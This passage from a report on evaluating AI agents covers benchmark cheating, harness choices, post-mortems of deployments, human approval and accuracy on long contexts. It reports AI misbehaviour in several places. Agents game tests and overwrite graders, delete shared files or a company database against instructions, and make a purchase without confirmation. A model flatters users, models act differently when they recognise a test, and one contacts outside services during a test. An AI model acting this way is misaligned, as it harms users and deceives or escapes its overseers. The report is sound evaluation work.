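| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
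| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large to be due to chance. Faisal notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

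Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad. It includes a case where an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A company would want to know about such behavior, but the agent didn't necessarily gain a benchmark point by it. The cheating rates are therefore a better guide to how an agent behaves than to how much cheating inflates its scores.

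An agent's tendency to cheat also depends on its situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating could therefore be much more common in a product whose agents share their work than in a test of a single agent.

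Faulty tasks make the problem worse. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* found that agents often cheat when a task is impossible, even if the instructions forbid it. GPT-5-mini cheated consistently, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely did. If a benchmark contains impossible tasks, an agent that cheats can therefore score higher than an honest one. Such tasks can also be dangerous to run. In one of the UK institute's tests, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code that contacted outside internet services and set off a security alert.

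The same study compared how often Claude Opus 4 cheated when it stated in its reasoning that it was in a test and when it stated that it was in real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, benchmarks will make it look more trustworthy than it is. They could also make a model look less trustworthy than it is, if it treats a test as a game and takes more care with real customers. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it is being tested, but it may also recognize a test without writing so. A product team can reduce the problem by building its tests from real requests and running them with the same instructions and tools that the product uses for customers.

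Test designers can make cheating harder to do and easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or a model judge. This method misses any shortcut the designer didn't plant. Shi and colleagues run the grader in a separate environment, because an agent that shares one with the grader can overwrite the grader's code and give itself a pass.

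Model makers seem able to reduce cheating too, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests. But agents also cheat outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which a model labeled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks those users gave their agents.

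### Choosing which results to publish

A model's maker can choose the harness, settings and benchmark that show the model at its best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the openly available harness SWE-agent, and 72–75% with one from its maker, xAI. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart with the standard harness, so a company could move from last place to first by publishing its score from a better harness.

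Benchmark scores also depend on the model's settings. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its default "medium" reasoning effort, which limits how much the model works through a problem before answering. They warn that public leaderboards often show its results at "extra-high" effort. A company that pays for medium effort shouldn't expect to match a score measured at extra-high effort.

Even with a single setup, a maker can raise its reported score slightly by publishing its best run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, the best of ten runs would typically score about 2.3 points above the average by luck alone.

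One good reason to let makers use their own harnesses is that a customer who buys Claude Code gets its harness, so 55.4% is the more relevant score for that customer. Another is that a standard harness may suit one model better than another. Zhang and colleagues accept this and ask for disclosure and for comparisons that either keep the harness fixed or vary it systematically.

Companies can also tailor their models to popular benchmarks. Shi and colleagues found the fastest progress in mathematics and software engineering, which have many leaderboards, and suggest that frequent measurement encourages companies to optimize for the measured tasks. Another explanation, which could also be true, is that these fields have many problems that can be checked automatically, which makes them good for training. In either case, rapid gains in coding scores may not carry over to work that is harder to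 check. Even within software engineering, the best models have almost mastered short programming problems but still struggle to make existing programs run faster.

### Tasks unlike the product's work

A SWE-bench task ends when an agent's code passes or fails the tests. The task doesn't involve a customer who changes their mind or a live database that the agent could damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's working database despite instructions forbidding it. A benchmark that checks only the final code can't measure that kind of harm.

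Such incidents show that the fit can be poor, but not how poor it usually is. Shi and colleagues have more systematic evidence. They ran eight models, each with two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks, then hid half of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 6.3 points, compared with 11.7 points for guessing each benchmark's average score.

The errors varied with the kind of work. The typical error was 0.4 points for HumanEvalFix, a set of small program repairs, 12 points for MedAgentBench, which involves patient records, and 20 points for FinanceAgent, which has 50 questions about companies' financial filings. A team building a coding assistant can therefore learn a fair amount from general benchmarks, but a team building a financial analysis tool would do better with a test much closer to its own work.

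OpenAI points to GDPval as one alternative. Experts in each occupation write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. This addresses both leaks and poor fit, but OpenAI acknowledges that it takes a lot of resources. GDPval also tests an occupation in general rather than one company's rules.

### What benchmarks agree on

The best defense of benchmarks is that their scores mostly rise and fall together. Shi and colleagues analyzed the scores of 16 combinations of model and harness using principal component analysis, a method that finds shared patterns across many measurements. One pattern, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for 67.1% of the variation, and for 73.7% when all eight models used the same harness. The scores wouldn't move together this closely if each benchmark mostly reflected its own faults and leaked test data.

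The rankings agree too. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two benchmarks:

- ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. The researchers chose 12 benchmarks that were fairly independent of one another. Each of the other 42 had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. SWE-bench Verified was among the 42, so despite its faults, it ranked these models much as another benchmark did.

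Two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.7 can still differ in important ways in how they rank models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 on another. The Spearman correlation is 0.7, but the best model on the first benchmark is third on the second.

The models in this study also ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, two models that almost any reasonable test would put in the right order. A team usually has to choose between models of similar strength, and the agreement is likely to be weaker for those. Faults and leaks that affect all models similarly would leave the shared pattern intact, so the agreement can't show that the scores are accurate.

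The shared pattern is much weaker for individual tasks, where it accounts for only 32.0% of the variation. Averaging over a benchmark cancels out much of the randomness, but also many real differences in what models are good at. A product that handles a few kinds of request is more like a handful of tasks than an average over thousands.

Shi and colleagues also report that three tasks from each benchmark can reproduce its ranking of 16 systems with an average correlation of about 0.92. A team probably needs more testing than this suggests, because the researchers chose the three tasks after seeing how the same 16 systems had done on every task in the benchmark. Those three tasks might not rank new models as well.

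### Why a good ranking is not enough

Suppose the shop requires its refund agent to succeed with 95% of customers, and three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a benchmark. If they succeed on 75%, 82% and 88% of the shop's own requests, none of them is good enough. If they succeed on 96%, 97% and 98%, all three are, and the shop can buy the cheapest. The benchmark ranks the models correctly in both cases, but its scores don't show whether any of them meets the shop's requirement.

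A ranking does not show how far a model is from a target, and a benchmark score depends heavily on which tasks the designers chose. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called Harbor-Index from the 82 tasks that remained after their selection. The best result was only 28.0%, for GPT-5.5 with Codex, because the researchers had deliberately kept tasks that leading models failed. On 13 of the original 54 benchmarks, the best models score above 90%. After the researchers accounted for differences between models and harnesses, differences between benchmarks explained 75% of the remaining variation in scores.

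Harbor-Index can also mislead someone who uses it to compare models. Its tasks were selected based on the failures of three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro but not GPT-5.5. Some of Gemini's failures would have been bad luck, but others reflect real weaknesses, so this selection puts Gemini at a disadvantage against GPT-5.5.

The shop can use benchmarks to narrow dozens of models down to three or four, but it has to measure the success rate on its own requests. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the shop needs to test it on 59 unrelated tasks without a failure. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass all 59 less than one time in 20. If the agent fails once, the shop needs 93 tasks in total. The tasks must also resemble the requests that customers will make.

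## What do tests miss until a product is in use?

A shop testing a refund agent can write tasks only from requests it has seen or can imagine. Once the agent is live, customers will leave a conversation open over lunch, ask about products that didn't exist when the team wrote the tests, or all arrive at once the day after a sale. Teams therefore keep checking a product during and after its release.

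### Checks around a release

In a staged rollout, a team gives a new version to a small share of users or servers, called a canary group, then to more of them if nothing goes wrong. Rollback means returning to the previous version. The table, which draws partly on Anthropic's guide to evals, compares these with the other common methods.

| Method | What it can catch that a fixed test can't | When the team finds out |
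|---|---|---|
| Human approval of risky actions | A wrong action in a situation no test covered | Before the action |
| Staged rollout | Faults that depend on real traffic, servers or long sessions | Hours or days into the release, while most users still have the old version |
| A/B test | Changes in what users do, such as finishing a task or coming back | After days or weeks |
| Grading a sample of live traces | New kinds of request, and failures that nobody reported | After the conversation |
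| User reports | Problems that nobody anticipated | After the harm, sometimes weeks later |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it limits how long a fault lasts | After another method has found the fault |

Live traces are harder to grade than test tasks because nobody has written down the right outcome. In the interviews by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, every team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. Some teams had the judge rate its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence ones to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, a team would miss the judge's high-confidence mistakes. It is still unclear how well such judges work on live products. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, found only nine sources that had tested their methods in production.

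User reports are few and rarely explain what went wrong. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, 17 of whom collected user feedback. One worked on legal research, where an answer can fail in several specific ways and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Another team added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. But even teams with plenty of data often couldn't tell whether the instructions, the document search or the model had caused a failure, so they didn't know what to fix.

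*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can also pass every benchmark and still lose its users. The only sign the team will see is an unexplained fall in usage.

Rollback restores the software but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the refund agent has paid 40 customers twice, restoring the old version won't recover the money. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports on 50 agent harnesses and runtimes, 38 of them built for practical use. Of those 38, 37 offered human approval and 34 offered some form of rollback or undo, but only two had a way to compensate for side effects such as a payment.

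### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

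OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them. A model that flatters people will do well on a test of whether people liked its answers. A team that tunes a product on one signal needs to check the result with a different one.

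OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, 27 April, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The response was faster than in the cases below, but the release had reached everyone within two days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

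OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests. It also committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good, and planned to have volunteers try some models before release.

### Faults that reached only some users

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three server faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. In late August, a misconfiguration began occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made a model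 discard its most probable next token.

Anthropic's benchmarks and canary groups didn't detect the decline. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass the task. The routing error would also have been hard to detect with a small canary group. Suppose 10% of responses normally fail and every misrouted response fails too. At 0.8% misrouting, the failure rate rises only to 10.7%, and the team would need to grade about 28,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 16% misrouting, the failure rate is 24.4%, and about 100 responses from each version would be enough.

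These percentages don't show how concentrated the harm was. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on that server for the rest of the conversation, while other users noticed nothing. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different systems, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began.

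Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use, where they can encounter routing errors that don't exist on a test machine.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to the product.

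| Change | Result before release | What users noticed | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: lower default reasoning effort | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits | A less intelligent agent | 7 April |
| 26 March: removal of old reasoning after an hour's pause | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Forgetfulness and repetition | 10 April |
| 16 April: an instruction to write less | No decline in several weeks of testing | Worse code | 20 April |

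Only the March 26 change was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, to save the user money. The software instead cleared it on every later turn too, so the agent kept working without the record of its reasons. A test that runs without an hour's pause would never trigger this bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of them only on internal servers, also hid the bug inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

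The other two changes did what Anthropic intended. Its tests had detected the loss of quality from lower reasoning effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words at the end. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. With the values used earlier for two similar versions, a test of 1,000 tasks, each run once, would miss a 3-point drop about one time in three.

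Willison (2026) stressed that the harness, not the models, was at fault. Because each change affected different users at different times, the changes together looked like a vague general decline. The tech publication LeadDev criticized the delay in *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) because developers went seven weeks without an explanation and many blamed themselves.

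Anthropic now plans to test each model broadly whenever it changes the instructions, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Changes that might reduce quality will go through a trial period and a gradual rollout. The company also had its automated reviewer check the faulty code from 26 March. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not, so a stronger model could have helped catch this harness fault before release.

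These accounts show that users can notice a problem weeks before a company confirms it. OpenAI confirmed its problem within days, probably because its update reached everyone at once and anyone could recognize the flattery in a single conversation. The accounts can't show how often tests fail, because companies seldom publish post-mortems about faults their tests caught.

### Why a product can change when its code doesn't

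A company that used Claude through Anthropic's servers in August 2025 could have got worse answers without changing anything. A provider may also update or retire a model on purpose. Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones, because they had developed their instructions and tests around the old model's behavior and a newer model broke the agent. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software, found that 22% of them still used GPT-4o in March 2026, nearly two years after its release.

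A provider's capacity varies too. In Datadog's data, 5% of model calls failed in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send, caused 60% of the February failures and nearly a third of those in March. At the March rate, an agent that makes ten calls per task would hit at least one failure in 18% of tasks if failures were independent and the harness never retried. Retrying helps with isolated failures, but when many agents retry at once, they add to the overload.

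Tools and documents also change. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician then follows it. Each part of the system may appear to work correctly on its own.

Even if all of these stay the same, customers may start asking for different things. Suppose the refund agent succeeds with 95% of simple returns and 70% of exchanges. If exchanges rise from 10% to 40% of requests after Christmas, its overall success rate falls from 92.5% to 85%, although it is no worse at either task.

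Rerunning the old tests on a schedule can reveal that a model or tool has changed, provided the tests use the live versions. But the test requests stay the same, so the team has to keep reading and grading recent conversations to detect changes in what customers want.

### How companies check deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, combined 20 interviews with a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. The research ran from April to November 2025. Most of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks, and human checking was the most common form of evaluation.

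The teams in the study also restricted their agents. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a sequence of steps that engineers had set in advance. Of 60 survey respondents, 47% said their agent took fewer than five steps before a person stepped in. Just over half of the agents mainly served the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before they reach a customer. One agent that investigated technical faults could read the company's systems but not change them, and wrote reports for engineers to act on. The researchers conclude that teams get reliability mainly by restricting agents in these ways.

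Many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks, and some questions had only about 30 answers, so the percentages are rough. Because the study covers agents that reached users, it can't show whether abandoned projects had fewer restrictions.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a slightly later and larger survey, collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. Of the respondents, 57% had agents in production. Overall, 89% had some way to observe what their agents did, but only 52% ran tests before release and 37% evaluated live use. Among those with agents in production, 45% evaluated live use and 23% did no evaluation. Many companies therefore collect records that they don't grade. LangChain sells software for observing and testing agents, and 63% of respondents worked in technology, so companies in general may do less of both.

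### When is a failure rate acceptable?

Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of its decisions wrong and handles 1,000 requests a day. If it only drafts refunds and a member of staff catches 90% of the errors, the shop sends out five wrong refunds a day. If the agent pays refunds without approval, the shop sends out 50. An unattended agent also keeps making the same mistake until somebody notices. If that takes four days, the shop has to correct 200 wrong refunds, while a mistake caught at approval takes a few minutes of somebody's time.

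More generally, if p is the agent's error rate and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, the rate of errors that get through is

- p(1 − c)

To match the reviewed agent in this example, an unattended agent would need an error rate of 0.5%.

The value of c is hard to know. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues counted teams that use human review but didn't measure how many errors the reviewers catch. A person who has approved hundreds of correct refunds may stop reading them closely, and Pan, Hong and Xie list this excessive trust in automation among the causes of failure. They also cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government. It contained a made-up court quotation and nonexistent references, apparently written by AI, and somebody could have checked the references before delivery. A shop can estimate c by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and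 counting how many its staff reject.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much damage a failure can do. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No practical amount of testing can show that an agent is that safe. Even showing with 95% confidence that a disastrous action happens less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 trials in which it never happens. It is more practical to remove the agent's ability to take such actions, or to require approval for them.

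The software has to require that approval. Rabanser and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. If the payment tool can't run until a person has approved the amount, the agent can't skip the step. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving it no more authority than untrusted software.

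Some buyers already choose a model based on how it fails. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a public institution compared ten models and selected Mistral-Small-2603, even though it was one of the least productive, because none of the files it wrote in the test contradicted the institution's records. Staff can see when an agent has left work undone and do it themselves, but they may not notice a false entry in a finished file.

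Public records of accidents help little in setting an acceptable rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events involving agents from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, a system built on generative AI took some action, and 81 of those caused actual harm. People are more likely to report harmful mistakes, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident, so these figures don't show that 24% of agents' mistakes cause harm.

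A shop can collect better evidence from its own approvals. Each time an employee accepts or corrects a proposed refund, the shop gets a graded result on a real request. If the error rate for refunds under $20 stays low for several months, and the staff reliably reject the deliberate errors, the shop could let the agent pay those refunds without approval and have employees continue to approve larger ones.

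## Why can a longer input make a model less accurate?

Test tasks are often short, but a real conversation can run for hours and fill the context with old messages, tool results and documents. Suppose the shop's refund agent correctly explains at the start of a conversation that an order allows only one return or exchange. Two hundred messages later, it promises the same customer both. Engineers often call this kind of decline "context rot", but at least four different things could have gone wrong:

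- The conversation outgrew the context window, and the harness cut out the page with the rule.
- The rule was still in the context, but the model overlooked it.
- The model followed some other text, such as last year's policy.
- The model had made a mistake earlier in the conversation and built on it.

A larger context window would prevent only the loss of the page.

### Text that no longer fits

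Published scores for long inputs often include cases where part of the input was removed, without showing it. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens, and removed the middle of any input that was too long for a model. The score of GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. Its window holds only 200,000 tokens, according to *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), so some of the material was missing at the greater length.

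The same problem affects GPT-5.2, which has a context window of 400,000 tokens. It scored 73.7 on lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 58.2 on lengths up to a million. The scoring formula gives longer inputs more weight, so tests at 512,000 tokens and above account for about 63% of the parts of the million-token score that vary with length. GPT-5.2 could not have read any of those inputs in full.

### Facts the model overlooks

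*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made it widely known that a model's accuracy can depend on where information appears in its input. The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and changed where that document appeared. Models were most accurate when it was near the beginning or end, and least accurate when it was in the middle.

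Later results are mixed. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models by planting a sentence at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths, and found no notable difference between positions. But *General Decision Models* (2026) found the weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The effect probably depends on the task. In another of Chroma's tests, models had to copy a long text that repeated one word, except for a single different word, and they placed the different word correctly more often when it came early.

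Wording also affects how quickly accuracy falls as the input grows. For each of two questions, Chroma wrote eight answers that varied in how closely they resembled the question. In short texts, the stronger models could find even the least similar answers. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for those answers than for ones worded more like the question. A customer who writes that a chair "turned up in bits" may therefore be harder to help in a long conversation than one who uses the policy's phrase, "damaged on delivery".

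### Text that misleads

Chroma also added sentences that nearly answered the question. The question was what writing advice the narrator's college classmate had given, and the answer was to write every week. One of the misleading sentences said a college professor had advised writing every day. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

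A more realistic test used 306 questions about past chats. Each model answered each question twice, once with the full history, averaging 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the full history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting.

Chroma sells software for searching documents, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The short versions came from people who knew which parts mattered, so the comparison shows the most a team could gain from perfect selection. Real search software will sometimes leave out the part that matters.

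### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer input lowers accuracy even when a model can find everything it needs. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question in short problems. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy out both the facts and the question word for word. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B copied the text perfectly 97% of the time with or without the filler, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the filler was added.

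The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. Finally, they blocked the model from using the filler tokens at all, so that the filler only increased the distance between the facts and the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 filler tokens in each case.

| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Spaces | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
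| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 |

Padding the input with spaces reduced accuracy less than padding it with essays, so distraction explains part of the loss. On MMLU, however, most of the loss remained even with spaces. The individual figures are rough because the researchers ran each experiment only once, and on two tasks blocked filler reduced accuracy more than essays did.

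The paper's summary gives the losses as 13.9% to 85%, and other papers, such as *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), have repeated this range as a general fact about language models. But the figures are percentage points, and they match results for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Larger models lost less accuracy in the test with spaces. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school maths. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its results on two other tasks are identical to the decimal, which suggests a copying error in the paper's table. The researchers didn't check whether these larger models could copy out the facts, because some refused to recite long inputs.

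### What is known about the cause

A model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token should influence the next step. It gives every token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

- wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Every extra token adds to the sum in the denominator, so the weight on a relevant token shrinks unless its score rises. Suppose the term e^(sᵢ) for the relevant token is 1,000 times as large as for any other. That token gets about half of the total weight among 1,000 tokens, but about 1% among 100,000. This calculation can't predict how much accuracy will fall, because a model repeats it many times with different scores, and training can make the gaps between scores much larger.

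Diluted attention also can't explain the loss of accuracy when the filler was blocked, since the blocked tokens received no weight. Du and colleagues favor an explanation from earlier research, that training leaves models better at handling some positions in the input than others. Anthropic similarly notes in its guide to context engineering that short texts are more common than long ones in training data, so models are trained less on connecting distant passages. This is plausible, but Du and colleagues didn't test it by training the same model on more long texts. Models also probably don't encounter blocked-out gaps in training, so the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the loss.

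A longer input can lower accuracy even when the facts are right next to the question, so the distance between them isn't the only cause either. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7 to 20 points when the researchers put 30,000 spaces before the facts.

Chroma also found that all 18 models found the planted sentence more easily when the sentences around it were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. The number of tokens therefore can't be the only thing that affects accuracy. Chroma doesn't explain why the order matters.

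### Mistakes carried through a conversation

A model can go wrong even in a short conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One was to work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three, and may then try to revise that answer instead of starting again.

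The researchers tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each setting. On average, models performed 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces across several messages than when they received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate at writing tool calls fell from 97.8% to 36.3%. When models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

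Most of the decline was in reliability. Scores at the 90th percentile of repeated runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Even with the temperature set to zero, the gap was about 30 points in the two models tested. Models answered too early, relied too heavily on their own earlier answers, and wrote long replies full of assumptions. Translation was an exception. GPT-4o did no worse when it received a document two sentences at a time, because new sentences didn't change the translation of the old ones.

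Earlier messages in a conversation can make a model less accurate. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% when it received all the pieces as a list in a new conversation, but 76.6% when it received them one by one and then again as a complete list at the end. It had all the information both times, so the difference of about 14 points must come from what was already in the conversation. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model for a summary of everything they have said so far and start a new conversation with that summary.

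These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the users were simulated, so the figures may differ for current products. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the simulated user always supplied every necessary detail by the end.

### Advertised and usable length

A model's usable length is how much text it can handle while still doing a particular job well enough. This length varies by job and is different from the advertised context window.

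The best-known test of long inputs, "needle in a haystack", asks a model to find one sentence planted in unrelated text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models on inputs of 512,000 tokens and found that they scored close to the maximum when they only had to recall stated facts, as in this test. But when the answer depended on a long series of changes, the same models often did no better than guessing. In one task, the input described balls under cups on 100 tables and a long list of swaps, and the model had to say where the balls on one table ended up.

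A test that asks a model to find one sentence overstates how much text the model can use reliably, because most jobs depend on more than one fact. If a model finds and correctly applies each fact 99% of the time, and a task depends on 50 facts, it will get all 50 right only about 61% of the time. A refund agent has this problem when it calculates what a customer is owed after dozens of changes to an order. Yen and colleagues told the models they tested not to solve such tasks with code, but a product could avoid much of the difficulty by letting the model write a short program to keep count, or by storing the current state of the order in a database.

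*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that, at about 128,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks but far worse on harder tasks of the same length. In LOCA-bench, where agents gather information with tools, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7% as the material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

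In tests by Huang and colleagues, retrieval was among the abilities that declined most, which seems to contradict the finding that recall is nearly solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85.0 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens to 49.7 on inputs of up to a million. The likely reason is that the test contains eight similar items, and the model has to pick the right one. Current models can find a unique sentence in a very long text but still have difficulty telling similar passages apart.

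Longer inputs also reduce accuracy more in some models than in others. Extending the range of input lengths from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the overall score by 24% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Seven of the 26 models moved at least two places in the ranking. Neither ATLAS nor LEAPS covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. A team can measure the usable input length for its own product by running the same test requests with 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens of real conversation history added.

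### Is less context always better?

In several of these experiments, models did better with short inputs. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B first copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only those facts. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The same method raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4 points on a test of answering questions from documents. The method works only if the model can find the relevant facts in the long input.

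*You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks if the harness keeps their context short through frequent compaction. It also finds that on some open models, generating a token late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much as generating an early one. These results support keeping contexts short to save money, but they don't show that doing so makes agents more accurate.

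Longer inputs help when the extra text contains something the model needs. Suppose the refund agent searches the shop's policies before answering. Its success rate is roughly the chance that the search results include the right rule, multiplied by the chance that the model then applies it. The invented figures below show how one chance can rise while the other falls.

| Documents supplied | Right rule included | Model applies it | Overall success |
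|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 100 | 99% | 75% | 74% |

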